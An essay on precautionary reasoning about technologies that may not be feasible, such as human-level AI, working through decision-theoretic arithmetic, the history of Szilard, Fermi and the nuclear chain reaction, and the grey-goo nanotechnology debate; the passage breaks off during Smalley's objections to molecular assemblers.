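# Precautionary reasoning about the possibility of AI: when to plan for a technology that may not be feasible

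## The argument, its terms and its arithmetic

Precautionary reasoning about a technology concerns how to prepare for something that people may never manage to build. The doubt is about feasibility, meaning whether anyone can build the technology at all, rather than when it will arrive or what form it will take. Physicists in the 1930s were unsure whether a nuclear chain reaction was feasible. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether human-level AI and superintelligence are. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be able to do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Such technologies would matter enormously if they worked, and governments, laboratories and firms have had to decide how much to spend on preparing for them before anyone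 knew whether they were feasible.

A common answer is to plan as if the technology is possible, because planning for something that proves impossible does little harm, while failing to plan for something that proves possible could do a great deal. Critics reply that people can defend almost any fear this way. Environmental law has a similar, older dispute over the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat.

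### The argument in premises

1. The technology may be feasible: nobody has built it, and nobody has shown that building it is impossible.
2. If it arrives and people have not prepared, the loss will be very large.
3. Preparing costs little next to that loss.
4. So people should prepare as if the technology is possible.

The fourth line is a policy, so somebody can accept it and still think the technology will probably never work, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines looking for mislaid ammunition. He opens a revolver, checks it carefully and finds it empty. He would then say he knows it is unloaded. But if somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he would refuse. His evidence is the same, but he thinks it rational to go back from full belief to uncertainty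 when the stakes change.

Chemical regulators routinely take this approach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes how toxicologists set an acceptable dose for people by dividing an exposure that proved acceptable in animal experiments by a safety factor, usually 100. They use this factor as a default until better information comes in, without claiming that people are a hundred times as sensitive as the animals.

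Some precautionary thinkers do make recommendations about what to believe. The German philosopher Hans Jonas wanted to give pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics answered that anyone who systematically discounts the evidence on one side will get a distorted picture of the world. A planner can avoid this by estimating feasibility as honestly as possible and considering the stakes only when deciding what to do.

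The argument is incomplete because its premises neither guarantee that preparation would work nor show that people would lose by waiting until the technology looks closer.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle was a response to a history of regulators acting too late. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, regulators lacked scientific proof of a link between asbestos and lung disease, and by the time they had it, they could no longer prevent much of the damage. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, date the principle's first major appearance in an international treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted a version of it for pollutants.

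Two later texts have become the usual reference points. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains a statement that 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on at a weekend meeting. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

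The Rio Declaration is the standard example of a weak version of the principle, under which uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Under a strong version, an activity must stop until its proponents show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement is closer to the strong version, but how close depends on how much proof it requires from proponents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the requirement as proof of safety up to some threshold, and treats the idea that proponents must prove safety with absolute certainty as a misconception.

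Scholars disagree about whether the weak version is worth having. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company can take no precautions at all and still comply fully with Rio, as long as it does not give scientific uncertainty as its reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers weak versions trivial because he thinks everybody already follows them. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues instead that a weak version, taken seriously, rules out any decision method that leads to inaction whenever probabilities are missing, and that this counts against cost-benefit analysis in many cases. Opponents of regulation have often argued from the absence of final proof, which supports Steel's view. For a technology of unknown feasibility, the weak version rules out the argument that planning can wait until somebody proves the technology will work, but it does not settle how much planning to do.

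In a 2002 paper that Turner and Hartzell take as their starting point, the philosopher Neil Manson gave a more useful way of comparing versions of the precautionary principle. On his analysis, every version has a damage condition (the harm at issue), a knowledge condition (how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm) and a remedy (what they should then do). The planning argument has the same three parts.

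| Version | Damage | State of knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Short of full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Harm to human health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| The planning argument | A very large loss if the technology arrives and people are unprepared | Nobody knows whether the technology is feasible | Preparation |

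The resemblance is limited because Rio and Wingspread mostly concern existing activities that may or may not do harm, whereas the last row concerns an activity that may never exist. This limits how well the environmental record can support the third premise, that preparing is cheap. Steel reviewed cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that often no regulation had followed, and that where it had, the measures were mostly narrow and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. That is decent evidence that needless precautions against real substances have cost little, but weaker evidence about preparing for a machine that may never exist, where the whole outlay could be wasted.

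Turner and Hartzell also notice a tension between the knowledge condition and the remedy, since it is unclear how people who understand so little about the causes of a harm can know which precautions would be effective. The difficulty is worse with an unbuilt technology, because the people preparing have to guess what it will look like.

### Planning and restriction

Manson's third slot, the remedy, can be anything from a research grant to a ban. Planning means preparing for a technology, through research, monitoring, standards or laws held ready, without stopping anyone from building it. Restriction means slowing, limiting or forbidding the work. Much confusion comes from arguing for one and then concluding that the other is justified.

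Turner and Hartzell divide precautionary measures into four kinds: abstaining from an activity, making harm from it less likely, reducing the harm while the activity goes on, and repairing the damage afterwards. Restricting a technology means abstaining from it wholly or partly, while planning for it consists mostly of the other three.

The third premise is much easier to defend for planning than for restriction. A planning programme requires money for salaries and equipment, and some of officials' time. A restriction requires these too, and society loses whatever good the technology would have done. Restriction also faces the objection that a strong precautionary principle contradicts itself, because forbidding things is risky as well.

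Remedies also differ in how much people learn from them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall wants a precautionary remedy both to protect people and to produce evidence about the threat, and he would accept weaker initial evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more. Research and monitoring do well by that standard, but a ban on work on the technology may do badly, since it could prevent the experiments that would show whether the technology is feasible.

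### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

Decision theorists use "risk" for situations where people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as with a fair die. They use "uncertainty" where people know the possible outcomes but have no probabilities, or only imprecise ones. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, adds "great uncertainty", where people may also not know what their options are, what could follow from each, whether they can rely on the experts, or how they should value the results.

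Hansson puts most unrealised technologies in this last group. Often people can describe such a technology only by its function, with no physical design for it. Risk analysts have good methods for estimating the chance that a known type of plant fails in a known way, but those methods are of little use here. The hoped-for benefits are equally uncertain, as he observes, though enthusiasts tend to see the uncertainty only in forecasts of harm and opponents only in forecasts of benefit. He uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that draws a practical conclusion from the bare fact that something could happen, and he proposes tests for telling the serious ones from the rest.

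A technology may begin as a description of a function, then acquire a design, and later prototypes with a measurable failure rate, at which point ordinary risk analysis applies. Even early on, people usually have some sense of how likely it is, though one too vague to be called a probability. The arithmetic below uses exact numbers to make the argument's structure easier to see.

### When to prepare now, and when to wait

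The calculation needs five quantities:

- C, the cost of preparing;
- p, the chance that the technology arrives in the period considered;
- L, the loss if it arrives and people are unprepared;
- r, the share of that loss which preparation averts;
- q, the chance that warning comes too late to prepare.

The last of these depends on lead time: how long preparation takes, compared with how much warning the technology will give.

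Suppose first that waiting is not an option, so that people prepare now or never. Preparation averts a loss of rL, but only if the technology arrives, so its expected benefit is p times r times L. The rule is to prepare when

prL > C.

Suppose C = 1, p = 0.1 and rL = 50, with C and rL in, say, billions of dollars. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 50 = 5 and the cost is 1, so preparing is well worth it, even though the odds are nine to one against the technology arriving.

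Most planners can wait, however, and waiting changes the comparison. If rL = 50 represents a loss of 100, of which preparation averts half, the total costs are as follows.

| Course of action | Technology arrives | Technology does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 51 | 1 |
| Wait, and the warning comes in time | 51 | 0 |
| Wait, and the warning comes too late | 100 | 0 |

Half the loss, 50, falls on everyone if the technology arrives, whatever they did beforehand. It appears on both sides of the comparison and drops out. What remains for those who prepare now is the cost C, which they pay for certain. Those who wait pay nothing if the technology never comes. If it does come, there are two possibilities. With chance 1 − q the warning is early enough, and they pay C then. With chance q it is too late, and they suffer the loss rL that preparation would have averted. So people should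 prepare now when the certain cost is smaller than the expected cost of waiting:

C < p[(1 − q)C + qrL].

With the same numbers and a 30 percent chance of late warning, the right side is 0.1 × (0.7 + 15) = 1.57. That exceeds 1, so preparing now is better. With a 10 percent chance of late warning, it is 0.1 × (0.9 + 5) = 0.59, so waiting is better. The technology is equally likely and equally dangerous in both cases. The better choice changes when q, the chance of late warning, is about 0.18.

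If q is 1, warning always comes too late and the second rule becomes the first. If q is 0, the right side is pC, which is smaller than C for any p below 1, so people should wait however large the loss L would be. An argument for preparing now therefore also needs a reason to think that the warning may come too late, and this is the second gap in the premises.

The other gap, whether preparation works, matters almost as much. The second rule assumes that early preparation works as well as late preparation, which is doubtful when nobody knows what form the technology will take. Suppose that people who prepare now avert only 40 of the 100, because some of their guesses are wrong and they cannot correct them later, while those who prepare after a warning avert 50. At q = 0.3, preparing now has a total expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 7. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × (0.7 × 51 + 0.3 × 100)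 = 6.57. A fairly modest loss of effectiveness is therefore enough to make waiting the better choice.

False alarms, by contrast, make waiting less attractive than the rule implies. If there can be a warning of a technology that then fails to appear, people who wait will also sometimes incur C unnecessarily.

Planners can also reduce q, the chance of late warning. In the example, monitoring the field closely might cut it from 0.3 to 0.1. This would change the best course from preparing now, at a cost of 1, to waiting, at an expected cost of 0.59. Monitoring is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 0.41, and a planner can justify it when the full programme would be premature.

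Economists have a more general account of why waiting can be valuable. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when people are uncertain about outcomes, expect to learn more, and face some choices they cannot undo, they should place extra value on choices they can undo. For example, a draft law is easier to undo than a large facility built for a technology that never arrives. But inaction can also be irreversible, as Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke argued about greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for a century or more.

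### When nobody can estimate p

Sometimes a planner only needs to know whether p is above or below a threshold. In the example, the now-or-never rule favours preparing at any p above 0.02. When waiting is possible, the threshold is about 0.06 if q is 0.3 and about 0.17 if q is 0.1. A planner who is sure only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.5 can settle the case where q is 0.3 without a more precise estimate, because that whole range is above 0.06.

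Expert estimates can be wrong, and Hansson argues that for a non-expert this possibility may be the main part of the risk. Suppose experts put p at 0.001, but a planner sees a one in ten chance that they have misjudged the whole question, in which case p would be closer to 0.3. The planner's estimate is then about 0.031, which is thirty times the experts' and on the other side of the now-or-never line. This arithmetic is legitimate but easy to abuse, because almost the entire result comes from two numbers that the planner made up.

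The trouble gets worse as L grows. If rL were fifty million, the now-or-never rule would favour preparing at any p above one in fifty million, a probability nobody can tell from zero. Arguments in which a huge payoff outweighs a probability too small to estimate are called Pascalian, after Pascal's wager on the existence of God. Manson compared the most extreme version of the precautionary principle with that wager.

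When p is unknown, one proposal is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. The philosopher Greg Bognar defends a rule of this kind. But the rule gives even odds to every technology that nobody can assess, so a planner with a list of a hundred such technologies would have to expect fifty of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the method creates an illusion of control, because it replaces an unknown probability with an invented one.

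Another proposal is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. In the example, the worst outcome is 51 for preparing now and 100 for waiting or never preparing, so maximin favours preparing now. The values of p and q don't affect this choice as long as arrival and late warning are both possible. A planner who follows maximin therefore does treat the technology as though it were certain to come.

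Maximin is hard to accept as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is one unit better, and would still select it if the better scenario had a probability of 0.99.

Maximin also advises against preparing if the preparation might fail completely. The worst outcome of preparing is then 101, the full loss plus the wasted cost, against 100 for doing nothing. A related rule, minimax regret, still recommends preparing. It selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse people do than the best they could have done. Preparing in vain gives a regret of 1, and failing to prepare when preparation would have worked gives a regret of 49. Chisholm and Clarke favour this rule for precaution, partly because, when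 the possible damage is large enough, it still recommends measures that may not work. Hansson has defended maximin against it, on the ground that precaution means avoiding the worst case.

The best-known attempt to keep maximin within bounds is a 2006 paper by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who adapted conditions from John Rawls. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Gardiner thinks maximin reasonable when four things hold:

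1. People have no knowledge of the probabilities, or at best very insecure knowledge.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures for them.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are in some adequate sense realistic.

Gardiner defends the conditions by arguing that they fit cases where precaution already seems right, such as buying insurance. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes the fit and offers a set of practices from navigation as a better match. The conditions are still useful as a checklist, whether or not they capture the essence of precaution.

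For a technology of unknown feasibility, the first condition often holds, and the third is the same as the argument's second premise. The second condition is again easier to meet for planning than for restriction. People who fund a modest planning programme give up little that they would miss. Forbidding a technology may mean giving up a great deal, which makes it hard to claim that the people who forbid it care little about the gains.

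The argument depends most on the fourth condition, realism. Without it, anyone who can describe a catastrophe can commit a maximin planner to preparing for it. The philosopher David Resnik, who defends a precautionary principle of his own, requires plausibility, which he distinguishes from probability. Scientists can judge a hypothesis plausible by its coherence, explanatory power, precision or analogy with known cases, even if they think the threat will almost certainly never occur. For a technology, that might mean asking whether it would break a known physical law, whether anything in nature already does the same thing, and whether its advocates have described the steps in enough detail for others to find mistakes.

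It is harder to decide how much evidence the precautionary principle should require. Turner and Hartzell show that a strict standard makes the principle useless in the uncertain cases it was meant for, while the loosest standard lets every risky activity count as a threat. A planner can ease the problem by requiring more evidence for more expensive precautions, so that little is needed to pay a few people to follow the research and much more is needed to build anything expensive.

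## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, left Germany in 1933, soon after Hitler took power, and went to London. That September he read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, had given a speech dismissing the idea of releasing atomic energy on an industrial scale as moonshine. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that he was thinking about the speech on a walk when he saw how a chain reaction could work. If an atom of some element released two neutrons (uncharged particles from the nucleus) whenever it absorbed one, those two could strike two more atoms and release four, and so on. A large enough mass of the element would then sustain the reaction. He did not know which element would do this, or whether any would.

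Leo Szilard's first candidate for a chain reaction was beryllium, because published atomic masses implied that it could break up and release a neutron. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. Hans Bethe later found that the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium cannot sustain a chain reaction.

In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the laws governing a chain reaction, including the idea of a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain one. He had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he did not want the patent to become public. An inventor in Britain could keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so he gave it to the Admiralty, which sealed it in 1936. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*,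 a 2014 conversation with the researcher Katja Grace, Wellerstein, a historian, suggested that Szilard also hoped the military officials who examined secret patents would take an interest and pay for research.

Wellerstein thinks the physicists who ignored Szilard had good reason. Szilard's patent presupposed a kind of nuclear reaction that nobody had observed, and no experiment supported his speculations about it. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, adds that the leading British physicists thought the proposed chain reaction unworkable, and that they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. In 1935 Szilard warned Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that many people would think action premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

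He also wanted to test all 92 known elements, and asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to pay for it. Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed. Szilard would eventually have reached uranium, but he might still not have noticed its atoms splitting. Enrico Fermi's team in Italy had split uranium atoms in 1934 by bombarding them with neutrons, but did not realise it because they expected a nucleus to gain or lose only a particle or two.

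By the end of 1938 Szilard had moved to America and ruled out his latest candidate, indium. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn discovered that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron, a process physicists soon called fission. Szilard heard the news in January from his friend Eugene Wigner at Princeton, and on the 26th he sent the Admiralty a telegram cancelling his letter. In the 36 days between the two messages, the technology had gone from an idea its inventor had abandoned to one that several physicists were taking seriously.

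### Fermi's 10 percent

Szilard reasoned that the fragments of a split uranium atom would be too heavy for their electric charge and would have to shed neutrons. If they shed enough, a chain reaction was possible. Fermi, by then a refugee at Columbia University, had thought of this too and talked about it at a meeting in Washington. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that they should keep the matter secret. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to ask Fermi what he meant.

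Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that somebody could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying.

Szilard thought this conversation set the pattern for all their later disagreements. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would work and taking every precaution. Fermi was applying a scientist's standard for making claims, and Szilard something closer to an engineer's standard for safety. One person can follow both standards, as Hansson does when he checks that a revolver is unloaded and still refuses to have it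 pointed at him. But Szilard and Fermi had to decide whether to publish their results, and no decision could satisfy them both.

Fermi's 10 percent matches the value of p in the worked example above. The decision on secrecy also could not wait, because nobody can recall a published result once it proves dangerous. The chance q of late warning is therefore 1, and the now-or-never rule applies: prepare when prL > C. At p = 0.1, secrecy is worthwhile if the loss it averts is more than ten times C. Here C was delayed publication, some lost credit and slower science, while L was a world war in which only Germany had atomic bombs. At Fermi's own estimate of p, that loss was large enough for Rabi's point to hold.

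The case for secrecy also depends on r, the share of the loss that a precaution averts, which Rabi's reply does not cover. Several physicists doubted that secrecy would avert much. Niels Bohr, visiting from Denmark, thought it would be difficult or impossible to keep important results from military experts. If the loss is 100 times the harm done by secrecy and p = 0.1, secrecy is worthwhile only if r is above 0.1. A physicist who thought secrecy would avert less than a tenth of the loss could therefore agree with Rabi and still publish.

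### The $2,000 experiment

Testing whether fission releases neutrons was cheap but difficult. An experimenter has to fire neutrons at uranium to split it, and must then distinguish any neutrons released by fission from the ones fired. Szilard had a solution from his 1934 work with radium borrowed from a London hospital. Gamma rays from radium knock slow neutrons out of beryllium. These slow neutrons can split uranium, and if the fission releases fast neutrons, the experimenter can use a detector to tell the two apart by their energy.

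Walter Zinn at Columbia already had a suitable detector, and Szilard sent to Oxford for a block of beryllium. He still needed a gram of radium, but his wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that the experiment would work. A less wealthy friend, an inventor, lent him $2,000, and he used it to rent the radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi, whose own experiment had been going badly, borrowed their neutron source and detected them too.

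In the earlier example, preparing costs 1 and averts a loss of 50, and the probability p that the technology is feasible is 0.1. Suppose a test can settle feasibility before anybody has to decide. A planner who would otherwise have prepared saves the cost in the nine cases out of ten where the technology is impossible, so the test is worth 0.9 on average. For a planner who would otherwise have done nothing, the test is worth 4.9 on average, because it brings a gain of 49 in the remaining case. If preparing costs a million dollars, even the first planner should be willing to pay up to $900,000 for the test.

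Szilard and Zinn's test showed that fission releases neutrons, but it did not settle whether a chain reaction was possible, because that also requires enough of the neutrons to reach other uranium atoms. The Columbia group estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. (The true figure is about 2.5.) Further tests in the spring convinced Szilard and Fermi that uranium in water would sustain a chain reaction, until the physicist George Placzek pointed out that the water would absorb too many neutrons. In July Szilard calculated that graphite should do better.

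Testing this required about $2,000 worth of graphite. Szilard asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him some. Its director of research refused, saying he was a gambling man himself but could not gamble with the stockholders' money. A government committee promised the money in October, but it did not arrive until the following spring. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 until the money arrived.

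A similar worry held up the next step. In June 1940 Szilard and other physicists met as official advisers to discuss spending about half a million dollars. The chairman, Lyman Briggs, began by announcing that the group would be dissolved after the meeting. If the government spent the money and a chain reaction proved impossible, he explained, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad that some of the advisers were foreigners or recent citizens. Officials had much more reason to fear blame for a wasted programme than for failing to start one.

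### Negative results and what people inferred from them

In 1940 *Scientific American* published an article by J. Harrington called "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". Harrington described a French experiment in which neutrons from split uranium atoms had split other atoms, but fewer each time, so the reaction died out. The French physicists cautioned that this might be true only of their set-up, a large mass of uranium under water. Harrington reported that most scientists thought it was very likely true in general.

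In *Don't Worry*, an essay that borrows the article's title, Anders Sandberg points out that engineers can change the conditions by slowing the neutrons with a moderator, such as graphite, or by using a form of uranium that fast neutrons split easily. He thinks a negative result is reassuring only if nobody can change the conditions, the result extends smoothly to other conditions, or the danger depends on the thing shown to be impossible.

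Szilard seems to have read about the same experiment early that year, in a paper by the French physicist Frédéric Joliot, and he drew the opposite conclusion. He thought uranium in water had come so close to a chain reaction that replacing the water with graphite should be enough to achieve one. Fermi said "Not much" when Szilard asked what he thought of the paper.

The sceptics were often right about the design they had in mind. Weart notes that Bohr, Fermi and the French group all considered an atomic bomb unlikely for many years, and that they were right about the bomb they then imagined, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating out a substantial quantity of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most readily, or making plutonium, an element not yet discovered. The Americans later made their bombs from these two materials.

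A cheap test can also give the wrong answer. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) describes how British and German scientists both measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and rejected it as a moderator. The Americans eventually told the British about the mistake. The Germans never discovered it and had to rely on scarce heavy water. Repeating the measurement with purer graphite would have cost far less than building a programme around the wrong material.

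### What secrecy and the letter to Roosevelt achieved

Secrecy was a restriction in the sense used here, though a mild one, because Szilard meant it to slow work in Germany. In February 1939 he wrote to Joliot in Paris, explaining the danger and promising a cable if the Americans agreed to withhold their results. No cable came for weeks, and a letter arrived from Fermi that did not mention secrecy, so the French assumed the plan had lapsed. On 18 March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

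Szilard's friends then asked the French physicists by telegram to hold back further results. Physicists in America and Britain had agreed to cooperate, and Bohr was willing to ask his institute in Denmark to do the same. But the French believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep such a pact. They also needed to be first with discoveries to get money for research on nuclear power. On 22 April they published a measurement of how many neutrons each fission releases, which suggested that a chain reaction was possible. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the German war office started a project immediately afterward.

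Grace studied the episode in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New report*, a summary of her conclusions, credits Szilard with several correct predictions but assesses the results of his precautions less favourably. The patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. The secrecy campaign was more successful until Joliot published. His publication led several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but this may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. MIRI notes that nobody had separately checked these conclusions.

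Efforts at secrecy had more success in 1940. When Fermi measured how well graphite worked, Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the head of the physics department, sided with Szilard, and they did not publish it. Ord reports that Soviet scientists published a correct assessment of graphite that same year in the *Physical Review*, a leading American journal, and that the countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. The decision to withhold Fermi's figure therefore may not explain the German mistake about graphite. Secrecy also hurt the American project. Szilard recalled that the chemist Harold Urey was under orders not to discuss large-scale production of uranium-235 with him or Fermi, and that as a result no American physicist could combine the findings and tell the government that a bomb was practical.

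The best-known precaution was a letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. In response, Roosevelt appointed the committee that promised the graphite money. According to Grace, the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Wellerstein doubts that the letter much affected when the bomb was built. He places the turning point at a 1941 British report, which concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. Briggs, who chaired the American committee, filed the report away, and Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from the British programme, had to fly over to argue for it. The spending figures support Wellerstein's account. Ord puts American expenditure at $15 million in the three years before the government's major commitment in late 1942, and at $1.8 billion in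 the three years after.

### The fear of a German bomb

Szilard and many of his colleagues supported building the bomb because they believed Germany was building one. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that this was a mistake. In June 1942 Germany decided against a large programme. Its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed for other weapons. They also could not rule out that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Belfield concludes that the scientists' work mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by a decade, because the American government would have struggled to justify the spending in peacetime.

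This argument is hard to reconcile with the usual story of the letter to Roosevelt. If Grace and Wellerstein are right that the letter had little influence on the timing, it can't have done much to hasten the bomb. Belfield's case is stronger against the scientists as a group, including the British, whose report did change American policy. Ord names fear of a German bomb as a key motive for the British and American programmes.

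The fear was reasonable at the start. Germany had a nuclear project from 1939, and its scientists were still experimenting with reactors in February 1945. But the Allies could have tried harder to learn how far the project had got. Ord is surprised that they spied on it so little, given how much effort they put into sabotaging its heavy water supply. Belfield's main advice is to find out whether there is a race before joining one. This is the same argument for monitoring that follows from the arithmetic above, applied to a rival instead of a technology.

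The arithmetic also needs correcting in a case like this, because it assumed that preparing leaves p unchanged. That is true of studying a technology or drafting laws for it, but not of building it. In the example, at p = 0.1, the expected total is 6 with preparation and 10 without, so preparing is better. If preparing raises p to 0.18, its expected total also rises to 10, and if it raises p any further, doing nothing is better.

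A large programme is also hard to stop once its purpose has gone. By the spring of 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and Szilard began to ask what the bomb was now for. He raised this with James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who replied that the government had spent two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Szilard had foreseen some of this in December 1942, when the first reactor achieved a chain reaction in Chicago. He shook Fermi's hand and said he thought it would go down as a black day in history.

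### Whether 10 percent is a small chance

In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, denies that Rabi's reply is a Pascalian argument. He thinks anyone who plans a life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge benefit will almost certainly fail, and he refuses to justify large projects by multiplying tiny probabilities by huge impacts. But Rabi's reply concerned a 10 percent chance, which is a thousand times larger, and people routinely act on such odds in medicine and insurance.

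Yudkowsky mainly objects that Fermi's figure was too low. He knows of no physical reason for such a low figure, and he suspects that Fermi would have said 1 percent instead if he had foreseen Rabi's answer. He suggests asking two questions about an unproven technology. If it were possible, would anyone expect experimental proof by now? If it were impossible, would that mean physicists had missed some fact about nature? He thinks the answers for a chain reaction were no to the first and yes to the second, so Fermi should have treated it as the likely outcome.

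This argument is fairly persuasive for January 1939, when Szilard had physical grounds for thinking that fission fragments must emit neutrons. Yudkowsky also applies it to the 1930s as a whole, where it is weaker. In 1934 the published data made beryllium look promising, but the data were wrong. Before fission was discovered, nobody knew of a suitable reaction, and Wellerstein sees no good reason to have believed in one. Even in 1939, physicists had to measure how many neutrons fission released to know whether there were enough to sustain a chain reaction.

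MIRI researchers Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also limit the lesson in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, their retelling of the story on the website for their AI book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a sufficiently remote possibility is not worth thinking about, even if people might die of it. They don't say how remote it must be. Fermi's 10 percent is clearly too high to ignore, but the story offers little help with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or with one that nobody can estimate.

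People remember the conversation because the technology proved possible. If uranium had released no neutrons, Fermi's "Nuts!" would look like good judgement, and Szilard would be an obscure physicist whose secret patent covered something that did not work. He had already been wrong about beryllium and indium, but few people tell those stories. Even if uranium had failed too, the $2,000 experiment would have been worth the money. At Fermi's odds, nine out of ten such alarms would be false, and testing all ten would have cost $20,000.

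## Self-replicating nanomachines, 1986 to 2008

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler described the molecular assembler, a machine of molecular size that would build things by putting atoms or small molecules into place. He was building on a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman. Nobody has been able to test whether an assembler is feasible as quickly as Szilard and Zinn tested whether fission releases neutrons, which took them one afternoon. An assembler that could build almost anything could presumably build another assembler. Drexler supposed that each one takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. At that rate, one machine would double 36 times in ten hours and become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

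The doubling stops when the machines run out of material. If they need a tank of special chemicals, they can't spread beyond the tank. Drexler's worst case was a replicator (a machine that copies itself) that was tough enough to survive outdoors and feed on whatever it found there. He wrote that such machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that people interested in nanotechnology called grey goo. He added that they might be impossible to stop, "at least if we make no preparation".

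Drexler meant this as an argument for planning. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he recalled his fear that the public would be so taken with benefits such as a cure for cancer that it would ignore the risks. He also founded the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit, to help society prepare.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, used grey goo to argue for restriction in an essay for Wired (2000). He had read Drexler in the 1980s, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, had become practical. Joy now thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years". This was a large step from Hasslacher's news, because a molecular switch doesn't place atoms or copy itself.

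Joy also suggested that people should proceed with great caution if extinction is a "likely, or even possible" outcome of new technology. The words "or even possible" make this what Hansson calls a mere possibility argument. Dixon (2000), in *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems*, reported that Joy wanted a broader public discussion and raised the possibility that scientists might voluntarily give up some research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) disagreed, arguing in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better response.

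### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, attacked the idea of the assembler in *Scientific American*. He first explained that its supporters wanted it to copy itself because any useful output would take an enormous number of machines. A single machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about an ounce of material.

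He then argued that the machine could not work, for two reasons. The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that an assembler would have to hold every atom near the reaction site to control a chemical reaction, and there is no room for that many fingers because the fingers are themselves made of atoms. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom would often bond to the finger carrying it and could not be released.

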